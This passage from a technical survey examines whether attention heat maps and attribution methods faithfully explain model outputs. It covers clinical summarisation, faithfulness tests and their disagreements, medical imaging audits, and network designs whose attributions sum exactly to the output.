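| | Qwen3-8B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources in radiology reports (F1, %) | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| Finding sources in dialogues (F1, %) | 88.5 | 94.1 |
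| Detecting poor support from attention (AUROC) | 0.586 | 0.767 |
| Detecting poor support from text similarity (AUROC) | 0.697 | 0.764 |

The other ways of finding sources, such as asking the model to cite them, scored between 28% and 42%. Averaging over all heads worked very well here, though it has done poorly elsewhere. One reason may be that a summary stays close to its source, so many tokens in each sentence point to the same place and outnumber those that point elsewhere.

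Another reason is that the F1 scores measure how well ClinTrace's citations match the sentences that another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged to support each part of the summary. This is corroborative attribution, and it doesn't show how much the summary depended on those sentences. A model trained on radiology reports might write "no acute abnormality" whatever the findings contained, while attending to a sentence that happened to agree. ClinTrace would get full marks for citing that sentence. Yan and colleagues describe the attributions as "correlational, not causal".

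Agreement may matter most to someone checking a summary, since the link leads to the right part of the record, but the summary sentence can still be inaccurate. Among HuatuoGPT's sentences whose citations exactly matched the reference, Claude classified 37% as only partly supported or unsupported.

The groundedness score is meant to identify such sentences. For HuatuoGPT, withholding the 20% of sentences with the lowest scores raised the share that were fully supported from 61.7% to 72.6%. Out of 3,000 sentences, 600 would be withheld, about 490 of them not fully supported. Roughly 660 other sentences that were not fully supported would stay in the summaries without a flag.

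For Qwen3-8B, the score was little better than chance, and simple text similarity did better. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to HuatuoGPT's medical training. That is plausible, but the two models also start from different versions of Qwen, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. A hospital would need to test the score on its own model before relying on the flags.

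## How can a heat map be tested for faithfulness?

To test whether a heat map is faithful, and not just highlighting text that agrees with the answer, an experimenter has to change the stored items and check whether the output changes as the map predicts. A map can pass one such test and fail another because the tests check different predictions.

### The main tests

Each test follows one output score, such as the probability of the answer that the model gave.

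| Test | What the experimenter does | What a good map achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | Removes one item at a time | Scores proportional to the drops |
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the k top-ranked items together | A large drop |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the k top-ranked items | A small drop |
| Perturbation curves | Removes items in ranked order (deletion) or adds them in that order to an empty input (insertion), and measures the area under the curve | A small area for deletion, a large one for insertion |
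| Linear datamodeling score | Removes many random sets of items, and compares each output with the sum of the map's scores for the items left | A high rank correlation |

Single removal checks each item separately. The 2022 review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* calls for scores proportional to the drop in output when each item is removed, which is stricter than requiring the scores to rank the items correctly. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depended on the top items as a group, and sufficiency tests whether that group alone could support the output. The curves repeat these tests for many values of k, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff.

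*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a four-item example in which three tests each rate a different map highest. With all the items present, the model's score is 20. Removing one item at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Map's scores for items 1 to 4 | Top two items | Mean squared error on single removals (lower is better) | Drop without the top two (higher is better) | Drop with only the top two (lower is better) |
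|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

The map with scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predicts the effect of removing any one item but does worst on the other two tests. It ranks items 3 and 4 last because each can replace the other. Removing either one causes a drop of at most 2 points, but removing both causes a drop of 19.

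The paper argues that the tests disagree because a bright item could mean either that the output would fall without it or that the item is enough to support the output. Whoever presents the map has to say which meaning is intended, and that determines the right test.

The linear datamodeling score covers many combinations of stored items at once. We can apply it to the running example, where the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the contributions are 3, 1.5 and −1. With three items, only seven non-empty stores are possible, so we can test them all instead of sampling.

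| Items kept | Answer | Sum of weights | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.86 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.1 | −1 |

The rank correlation with the answers is 0.37 for the weights and 0.70 for the contributions. No map with one number per item could reach 1. The answer is 5 with item 1 alone, item 2 alone or the two together, so a perfect map would have to score both at zero. The last row would then get the same total as the rows that pair item 3 with one of them. The rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects, as AT2's training objective does.

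Some maps pass a faithfulness test by construction. One test checks whether the scores add up to the change in output between the real input and a blank one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to add up this way pass it trivially. The same goes for contributions, which add up to the answer whatever the network does. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that searches for the ranking with the best insertion and deletion areas. The search is a sensible way to find such a ranking, but a good area is then weak evidence that the map is faithful in any other sense.

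### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing part of a text or image usually means replacing it with something else, such as a mask symbol or a grey square. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a model trained without the mask symbol can't have learned from data how to respond to it. Its output on masked text then depends largely on its starting parameters and training settings. The score may drop because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because the model lost information it was using.

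The choice of replacement can also decide which map scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a linear model. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second matters more. But adding the same random noise to one input at a time changes the output three times as much for the first input as for the second. A map that multiplies gradients by inputs is therefore optimal when the test uses zeros, and a map of plain gradients is optimal when it uses noise.

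The ranking of the maps also changed considerably with the replacement when they ran deletion tests on an image classifier with more than 15 kinds of map. Insertion gave more stable rankings because it starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. This is worrying because insertion may mostly reward maps that quickly turn a bizarre image into a recognisable one.

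Picard and colleagues found no standard replacement that both removed information well and kept the image realistic. Most standard replacements left the classifier confident about some class even when they covered the whole image.

In a retrieval network, an experimenter can avoid part of this problem by excluding an item from the softmax without replacing it, provided the network still works with a smaller store.

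### Unequal amounts of retained text

Two maps can also get different scores because the test removes more text for one than for the other. Experimenters can easily avoid this by removing a fixed number of items, but it is a problem for "soft" tests, which treat each word's score as a probability. If a word scores 0.8, a soft sufficiency test keeps its vector 80% of the time and sets it to zero otherwise. A soft comprehensiveness test keeps it 20% of the time. The experimenter then measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move, relative to how far they move when every word's vector is set to zero.

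A map with generally high scores keeps more text, which helps it on soft sufficiency. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows how large this effect can be on film reviews.

| Source of the scores | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
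| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers did better than all six established methods in the comparison. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better than random numbers, and it also kept far more words than the established methods did.

In January 2026, Huang and Chan proposed keeping the same expected share of the words, π, for every map. They raise each map's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals π. Suppose three words score 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42. To keep 60% of the words on average, α must be 0.5, because the square roots of the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

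With this control, random scores had the worst average on sufficiency in both language models tested, so the correction works for that metric. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat several established methods on average.

The control makes the comparison between maps fairer, but one dataset can still determine which map has the best average comprehensiveness. In one of the models, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were several times larger than on the other four datasets, which is possible because the measure is not capped at 1. Grad-ELLM has the best average over all five datasets. Without BoolQ, it comes fourth, and value zeroing and attention move from below random to the top.

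Huang and Chan also run the test both with attention weights recomputed after words are removed and with the original weights held fixed. These versions are close to removing an item and zeroing its term, respectively.

### Does agreement between methods count as evidence?

Jain and Wallace argued against attention partly because it ranked words differently than gradients did. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) applied the same standard to five newer explanation methods, including LIME. They tested the methods on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, a small transformer, across five text classification tasks.

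| Average Kendall's τ | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five methods | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Between the five methods and attention | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The methods mostly disagreed with one another, and in DistilBERT they agreed more with attention than with each other. Anyone who rejects attention because of low agreement would therefore have to reject these methods too.

Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation between methods is largely uninformative about their quality. If there is one correct ranking, at most one of the methods can be right, and the correlations don't show which. If several rankings can be faithful, because each compresses a complicated computation in its own way, low agreement isn't evidence against any of the methods. The algebra of a single read supports the second possibility, since weights, score derivatives and removal effects can rank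 the same three items differently and all be correct.

High agreement between methods looks more promising as evidence of faithfulness. Neely and colleagues suggest that unrelated methods are unlikely to agree on a bad ranking, but concede that this depends on good rankings being rare. Methods can also agree because they share assumptions. On short film reviews, two of the five methods had a correlation of 0.87 in the recurrent network, but both measure importance by comparison with a blank text. If the blank text distorts one method's ranking, it could easily distort the other's.

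A heat map can still be tested by its correlation with the measured effects of an intervention, such as removing one word at a time. Removing a word shows what the network does without it, so a low correlation counts against a map presented as a guide to removal effects. Neely and colleagues go too far in treating removal as just another explanation method, which would make their argument apply to it as well. Jain and Wallace's correlations with removal are therefore still evidence about whether a map predicts removal effects, whereas their correlations with gradients show only that two measures differ. Even a correlation with removal should give extra weight to the top of the ranking, because Kendall's τ counts a swap between two trivial words as heavily as a swap between the two most important ones.

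### Heat maps of tissue slides

Medical imaging is a useful case for these tests because doctors may rely on the maps and some of the networks perform just one read. A digital tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, but it is usually labelled only as a whole, for example as "tumour" or "normal". In attention pooling, software cuts the slide into patches, often 256 pixels square, and an encoder turns each patch into a vector. A small network scores each vector, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and a classifier labels the slide from the weighted sum of the vectors. The heat map colours each patch's location by its weight, usually with the weights rescaled to span the full colour range.

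In the basic design, the encoder treats each patch separately and every slide gets the same learned query, so the algebra of a single read applies. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) derives the same score derivative for a linear classifier. Each patch's value is then the class score of a slide containing only that patch. Raising a bright patch's attention score therefore changes little if the patch supports the diagnosis about as much as the slide's average does.

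In *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025) warn that patches with low weights can still contribute substantially, which they attribute to the network's nonlinear steps. A large number of patches can be enough to cause this on its own. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) describe a network that maps every score to between 0 and 1 before the softmax. The exponentials then lie between 1 and 2.72, so no patch can have more than 2.72 times the weight of another. On a slide with 10,000 patches, the brightest patch has less than 0.03% of the weight. It looks decisive once the software stretches the colour scale to fit the range of weights, but removing it would probably not change the prediction.

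Hashimoto and colleagues instead test whether a bright patch differs significantly from similar normal tissue, correcting for the patch having been chosen because it was bright. This could show that a bright patch is ordinary tissue. But a patch can be clearly abnormal and still have had no effect on the network's diagnosis.

### An audit of chest X-ray models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. In July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, audited the heat maps of such models on questions about chest X-rays. They tested three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, along with LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL, and used two ordinary X-ray classifiers for comparison. The audit had three parts:

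1. **Overlap with boxes.** They checked whether the brightest tenth of the map fell inside boxes that radiologists had drawn around the finding. For the original MedGemma, the coverage score was 0.037 for the true boxes and between 0.042 and 0.052 for boxes in the wrong place.
2. **Pixel accuracy.** They used exact outlines instead of boxes. No vision-language model's map put more than 22% of its total brightness inside the outline.
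3. **Patch occlusion.** They covered each of 256 patches with grey in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. The rank correlation between attention and these effects was between −0.17 and −0.05 for the three versions of MedGemma, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL, which they tested on a coarser grid.

LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was almost nothing for its map to explain.

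Only occlusion tests faithfulness. The boxes and outlines mark where a radiologist would look, so a faithful map won't match them if the model used the wrong part of the image. In MedGemma, 15% to 18% of the occlusion effect fell inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with about 9% of the attention. The model's answers therefore depended on the relevant anatomy somewhat more than its attention maps suggested.

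Sadanandan and Behzadan report that every vision-language model failed at least one part of the audit and that the classifiers passed all three. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less so. They give outline figures for the classifiers, and insertion and deletion curves for one of them, but no classifier results for box overlap or occlusion. That classifier's map put 20.9% of its brightness inside the outlines, slightly less than the 21.4% of the best vision-language model. On insertion, its map beat a random order by 0.024, while the differences for the vision-language models were at most 0.024.

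The missing occlusion result matters most, because it would show whether a good map can pass this version of the test. Integrated gradients, a method that doesn't use attention weights, also had negative correlations with the occlusion effects in MedGemma. All the maps could be wrong, or covering patches with grey could be a poor measure of what the model used. Changing the colour of the cover never made the attention correlation positive, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. On another set of X-rays, the correlation for attention was about 0.06, so even its sign changes between datasets. The safest conclusion is that these maps, which average attention over all heads and several layers, can't be used to tell which patches the answers depend on.

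### What a breast MRI study found about the tests

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen studied the tests themselves in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026). They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, excluded it from the model's attention. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

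| Map | Black patches | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine the model's internal features with gradients, and gradient attention rollout adds gradients to ordinary rollout. With black patches, all three do about as well as a random order. The black was darker than anything in the real scans, and the model's confidence collapsed wherever the patches were placed. Attention masking clearly separates the maps from random. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the order of the two best methods changes with the replacement, but the failure with black patches is the stronger finding because those two methods' confidence intervals overlap.

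The study also shows how comparisons between the methods can be unfair. Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, but an attention map is the same for every class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore built a version of Grad-CAM that averages over the classes. Its deletion area was 0.475, compared with 0.336 for the class-specific version and 0.407 for last-layer attention, so much of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from targeting one class.

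The model was right on only 57% of 116 test scans. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a map can be faithful to an inaccurate model, but the methods might rank differently with a more accurate one.

### Training the weights to support the explanation

Chraki and colleagues tried to improve the map by changing how the network learns. Their method, CAR-MIL, adds a second attention module to a slide classifier. Both modules score the same patches, and their weighted sums go to the same classifier. Training adds up three penalties:

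L = L_cls + α L_diff + λ L_div

L_cls is the usual penalty for a wrong diagnosis by the main module. L_diff is small when replacing the main module's weights with the second module's lowers the score of the correct class more than the scores of the other classes. L_div keeps the two modules' attention scores close. The second module is therefore trained to find a small shift of attention that weakens the correct diagnosis. Its map should highlight evidence against that diagnosis, while the main map highlights evidence for it.

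The first test of CAR-MIL used sets of handwritten digits, where the label depends on whether the set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. This rule determines which digits count for or against each label. CAR-MIL's main map and an ordinary attention map both scored 86.8 out of 100 at finding the supporting digits. When the test also included opposing digits, CAR-MIL scored 89.7 and ordinary attention 53.1. Most of that gain came from having a second map, because ordinary attention had to use its lowest-weighted digits as opposing evidence. Passing the digits through the ordinary network one at a time scored 87.7, without any new training.

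On a second digit task, where the evidence depends on which pairs of digits occur together, the main map improved from 76.9 to 85.7.

On real slides, the largest gains came on the hardest tasks. AUC for predicting a mutation in lung cancer rose from 74.0 to 78.1, and balanced accuracy on seven types of breast tissue rose from 38.2% to 43.1%. Results varied by several points between runs. No other attention-based method did significantly better than CAR-MIL, though this doesn't establish that CAR-MIL significantly outperformed them.

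To test faithfulness, Chraki and colleagues removed patches from correctly classified slides, starting with the highest-ranked. The CAR-MIL network's confidence fell smoothly, while the ordinary network's fluctuated. This doesn't show that CAR-MIL's main map is more faithful, because they ranked its patches by the difference between its two maps and the ordinary network's patches by attention alone. One network may also be more sensitive to missing patches, however they are ranked. A fairer test would compare several rankings within each network.

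### A procedure for testing a map

Someone with access to the network can test a map as follows:

1. Write down the claim. For example, "removing the bright patches would lower the score for 'malignant' more than removing any other patches would."
2. Check that there is something to explain. Swap in an unrelated image or set of passages, and separately make the weights uniform. If the answer survives both, the map has little to say about it.
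3. Choose how to remove items. Exclude them from the softmax if each item's vector contains only that item's content. Otherwise remove them from the original input, and use at least two replacements.
4. Remove the top-ranked items, then restore them and remove everything else. Do this for several numbers of items, and record the change in the score as well as whether the answer changed.
5. Repeat step 4 with random sets of the same size and with a simple rival ranking, such as the patches nearest the centre. A map that doesn't beat these has failed.
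6. Remove a few hundred random sets and calculate the linear datamodeling score. If it is low although single removals match the map, look for items that can replace each other.
7. Run the same steps on many other inputs before trusting maps from this network in general. For a decision about one patient, test that patient's map, because a good average can hide a bad one.

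## Can a network be built so that its heat map is exact?

A designer can avoid some of this testing by building the network so that the numbers on the map add up to its output, with nothing left over. The simplest way is to store labels as values. An item labelled "dog" has a value of 1 for "dog" and 0 for every other label, and the weighted sum is the answer, with no further readout. The probability of a label is then the total weight of the items that carry it:

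P(label) = Σ α_i, over the items with that label

Each item's weight is exactly the probability it adds to its own label. Suppose four stored photos vote on a new one.

| Photo | Label | Weight | P(dog) without this photo | Answer without this photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.40 | 0.92 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.30 | 0.36 | cat |
| 3 | dog | 0.25 | 0.40 | cat |
| 4 | fox | 0.05 | 0.58 | dog |

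With all four photos, "dog" wins with 0.55, although the brightest photo on the map is a cat. The map therefore needs a different colour for each label.

When the stored values are labels, training can't shift them all by a constant, so the network has only one contribution map. The earlier bounds on removal also become simpler, because D is 1 and there is no further readout. Removing a photo can't change the answer if its weight is less than half the winner's lead. The lead here is 0.15 and the fox photo's weight is less than half of that, so removing it can't change the answer.

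The map shows exactly what each stored item contributes to the sum, but not how the output would change if an item were removed. For example, removing photo 1 raises the probability of "dog" to 0.92, even though photo 1 adds nothing to "dog".

### Voting for the next word

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) used this kind of vote to predict text. Their store has an entry for each of the 103 million words in a collection of Wikipedia articles. The entry's value is the word itself, and its key is a trained language model's internal vector for the text before that word. To predict a word, the system finds the 1,024 keys nearest to the query, applies a softmax to their negative squared distances, and adds up the weights for each word. Because each value is a single word, even though its key mixes information from many, joint encoding can affect which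 entries match but not what a matching entry contributes.

A pure vote gives no probability to a word that none of the retrieved entries holds. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore mixed it with the language model's own prediction:

P(word) = λ P_store(word) + (1 − λ) P_model(word)

Each entry now adds λα_i, and the map covers only the store's term. On Wikipedia text, the best λ was 0.25. With that value, if the store gives a word a probability of 0.8 and the model gives it 0.1, the total is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, and the map accounts for 73% of it. If the two probabilities are swapped, the total is 0.625 and the map accounts for only 4%. Anyone showing such a map should show this percentage too.

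The store improved predictions, reducing perplexity on Wikipedia from 18.65 to 16.12. When a model trained on Wikipedia predicted text from books, a store built from other books reduced perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47. The best λ on the books was 0.65, so the map covers more of the answer when the text is less like the model's training data. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses the same kind of store to attribute a model's output to individual tokens.

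In the first experiment, the stored text was also the model's training text, so deleting an entry removes its direct contribution to the prediction but not its influence, through training, on the keys and P_model.

Pointer networks choose their output from the words of the input. *Neural paraphrasing by automatically crawled and aligned sentence pairs* (2024) gives the probability of copying a word as the sum of the attention weights at every position where it occurs. A pure pointer can't produce a word that is missing from the input, so *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) adds an ordinary predictor and a learned gate between the two. The summariser in *Get To The Point* (2017) does the same. Its gate depends partly on the attention-weighted sum of the source text, so a source word can change the output by moving the gate even if the network doesn't copy it, and a map of the copying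 weights doesn't show this effect.

Ordinary transformers can also implement this kind of vote. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that two attention layers can score each earlier context by its overlap with the current one, then combine the tokens that followed those contexts, using weights that grow exponentially with the overlap. The proof constructs such a circuit, so it doesn't show that any particular head in a trained model works this way.

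### Making the words' contributions add up

Label voting works when the answer is already stored. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is harder, because the words matter in combination. *Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) describes a small transformer for this task whose word contributions add up exactly. Instead of the softmax, the transformer uses squared query–key products divided by their total, and its other steps are also built from products and squares.

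Each word's vector has a multiplier a_t, its amplitude, and an amplitude of zero means the word is absent. Let P be the probability of a class and b the share it would get with no information, about a third for each of the three classes. Tongloy and colleagues freeze every denominator at its value for the actual input. P − b then becomes a polynomial F in the amplitudes, and the evidence from word t is

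e(t) = a_t ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a_t)(ua) du, with Σ_t e(t) = P − b

As u runs from 0 to 1, all the words fade in together, and the integral adds up how strongly F responds to word t along the way. This method is called integrated gradients, and for most networks the integral can only be approximated. Here F is a polynomial of degree at most 200, so a standard integration rule gives the exact answer from 100 points. On 1,000 test pairs, the evidence added up to P − b to within 10⁻¹³, a difference due to rounding error.

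The sum is exact, but how it is divided among the words is partly a convention. Suppose two words act only through the term a₁²a₂, which is worth 0.3. The formula gives the first word 0.2 and the second 0.1. The Shapley value, which averages each word's effect over every order in which the words can be added, gives them 0.15 each.

The exact evidence did not reduce accuracy at this size. The table compares the network with a softmax transformer of the same size. The last two columns show how often deleting each method's top-ranked word, or its five lowest-ranked words, changed the answer.

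| Network | Accuracy (%) | Ranking method | First word deleted (%) | Last five deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 77.45 | Exact evidence | 44 | 1.2 |
| | | Gradient × input | 43 | 5.5 |
| | | Deleting each word in turn | 53 | 0.5 |
| Softmax | 76.62 | Integrated gradients | 31 | 10.3 |

A simple average of word vectors, which ignores word order, scored 77.79%, so the task may be too easy to show what the design gives up. A polynomial network scored 78.98% without the constraints that would let this one run on optical or quantum hardware.

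Exact evidence identified the most important word barely more often than gradient × input, which takes a single backward pass through the same network. Exact evidence was much better at identifying words that don't matter. Its overall ranking of the words had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the effects of deleting each one. This may be partly because deleting a word changes the denominators, which the formula holds fixed.

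### Patterns as stored items

The sum can also run over patterns that the network learned in training. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose last step is changed to rebuild the final internal vector from a few "prototypes", learned vectors that training keeps close to the vectors of real passages. Because the readout is linear, each word's score splits exactly into one term per active prototype and one for the residual, the part of the vector that the prototypes miss. For example, after a children's story says that a broken thing can be fixed "with a little", one prototype raises the score of "bit" and another raises that of "help".

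The residual is small but not negligible. In a model trained on such stories, removing it raised the loss by 0.64 from a baseline of 1.25. Removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.08, so the prediction depends mostly on them.

Ley and colleagues compared models with and without prototypes, using 1.6 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens. With one training corpus, average accuracy on seven tests was 48.95% with prototypes and 48.89% without. With another, it was 47.32% with prototypes and 49.67% without. Perplexity was worse with prototypes for both corpora.

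The map explains only the last step. The 48 ordinary layers before it determine which prototypes are active, and Ley and colleagues propose adding prototypes inside those layers as future work.

### Keeping some items and dropping the rest

Another approach lets the network use only part of the input and mark which part it used. An image classifier typically divides a picture into a grid, such as 7 by 7, computes a vector for each cell, and averages the vectors. *Bounded logit attention* (Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer, 2022) scores each cell and caps the scores at zero before the softmax, so all cells that reach the cap get equal weight. After training, the network averages only those cells' vectors, so the final classifier receives nothing directly from the others.

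On handwritten 3s and 8s, mean accuracy over 20 runs was 99.3% with this module and 99.4% without it, not a significant difference. An earlier selection method, L2X, scored 95.8% on the same task. On photos of cats and dogs, L2X reached 96% when it dimmed parts of the picture, but fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when it had to drop them completely. A selection map should therefore come with an accuracy figure from a network that completely drops the unselected parts.

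The map is exact for cells but not for pixels, because the cells are encoded jointly and a dropped region can therefore affect a cell that is kept. The selection step can also do some of the classification itself. When Baumhauer and colleagues let the scores depend on a summary of the whole picture, the module selected only one cell, and they suspected that the summary had let it "cheat".

### Tracing mistakes to training examples

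A store of training examples could help find bad data. Tran, Dam and colleagues (2020), in *Explain by Evidence*, built a memory network that chooses the answer to a question from several candidates. It summarises the training set in 2 to 64 memory cells. Each example updates the cell it matches best, moving that cell part of the way towards the example's vector. To judge a new candidate, the network takes a softmax-weighted sum of the cells, adds the candidate's own vector, and passes the result to a classifier.

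It was slightly more accurate than a similar model without the memory. With 32 cells, its mean average precision was 0.961 against 0.943 on one dataset and 0.933 against 0.920 on another.

To test the tracing, Tran and colleagues swapped 10% of the training labels. For each mistake the network then made, they took the most relevant cell and looked up the most similar examples in its group. On the first dataset, the top example had a swapped label for 80% of mistakes, compared with 19% for a similarity search in the ordinary model and 10% for random choice. On the second, the figures were 51%, 20% and 10%.

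This is a useful way to find labels worth checking, but it isn't an exact account of the answer. Each cell blends a group of examples, and the candidate's own vector reaches the classifier without passing through the memory. The cells also hold only the examples' text vectors, not their labels, so a swapped label can affect the answer only through the trained parameters, which a map of the cells doesn't cover. Retraining without the suspect examples would show whether they had caused the mistakes.

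### A store in every layer

In principle, a designer could replace all the trained parameters with stored examples. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, start from an old result about linear layers. Each step of gradient descent adds the product of an error signal e_t and an input x_t to the layer's weight matrix. If W₀ is the matrix before training, the trained layer's output for a new input x is

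Wx = W₀x + Σ_t (x_t · x) e_t

This is exactly a read over the whole training history without a softmax, with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

Irie and colleagues mapped the weights x_t · x for a network that recognises handwritten digits. For one image of a 6, some of the brightest training examples were 0s, although the network answered correctly. Adding up the weights for each digit worked better. When the network was right, the correct digit had the largest total in the last layer 84.7% of the time. These maps leave out the error signals, so they aren't the exact decomposition that the formula gives.

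Schlegel and colleagues later replaced the linear matching with softmax-like matching. The sum no longer reduces to a fixed matrix, so each layer has to keep its key-value pairs, and it adds new ones throughout training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photos, these growing networks were more accurate than conventional ones trained with several common methods, but a conventional network trained with a more advanced method did best on CIFAR-100.

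If every layer has a store, each layer's output can be split exactly into contributions from its stored items, but the whole prediction can't. The first layer's output helps form the second layer's query, and the softmax there exponentiates the resulting scores. Suppose an item in the second layer has a score of 2, with 1 coming from each of two examples stored in the first layer, and the only competing item scores 0. The first item gets a weight of 0.88. Removing either example lowers that weight by 0.15, to 0.73, but removing both lowers it by 0.38, to 0.50. Because the joint loss is more than the two separate losses combined, the first layer's exact sum doesn't determine how much of the second layer's weight to credit to each example.

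The stored values are also hard to interpret because they are corrections rather than labels. An example that the network already classified correctly with high confidence produces a correction close to zero, so it can match a query perfectly and contribute almost nothing. Each correction also depends on the network's state at the time, which depends on all the earlier examples, so deleting a stored pair is different from training without that example.

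Even a single layer's weights can be misleading. Schlegel and colleagues give each entry a multiplier in the softmax total, and their learning rule sometimes makes this multiplier negative. One remedy is to set negative multipliers to zero. An entry with a zero multiplier has no share of the total, so a map of the weights would leave it blank, but it still adds its stored value to the output.

Memory is the main practical obstacle. Fifty passes over the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 produce 2.5 million pairs in each layer. A hybrid version stores a pair only when its key is far enough from the existing keys, and adjusts the stored pairs with ordinary training. It matched the full version at a small fraction of the size, but an adjusted pair can no longer be traced to a single training example.

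### Why the keys matched, and whether the items are true

An exact sum does not explain its weights. Khandelwal and colleagues took the keys from six different points in their language model's final layer, and validation perplexity ranged from 16.06 to 17.14. The stored text was the same each time, but the votes must have differed. Each version has an exact map of its own vote, but none of those maps shows why its keys matched the query, which depends on the model that computed the keys.

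The stored items can also contain errors. Suppose photo 2 in the first example shows a wolf, but someone labelled it "dog". The map would still correctly show it adding 0.30 to "dog", and without it the answer would be "cat". Nothing on the map would distinguish it from photo 3, whose label is right.
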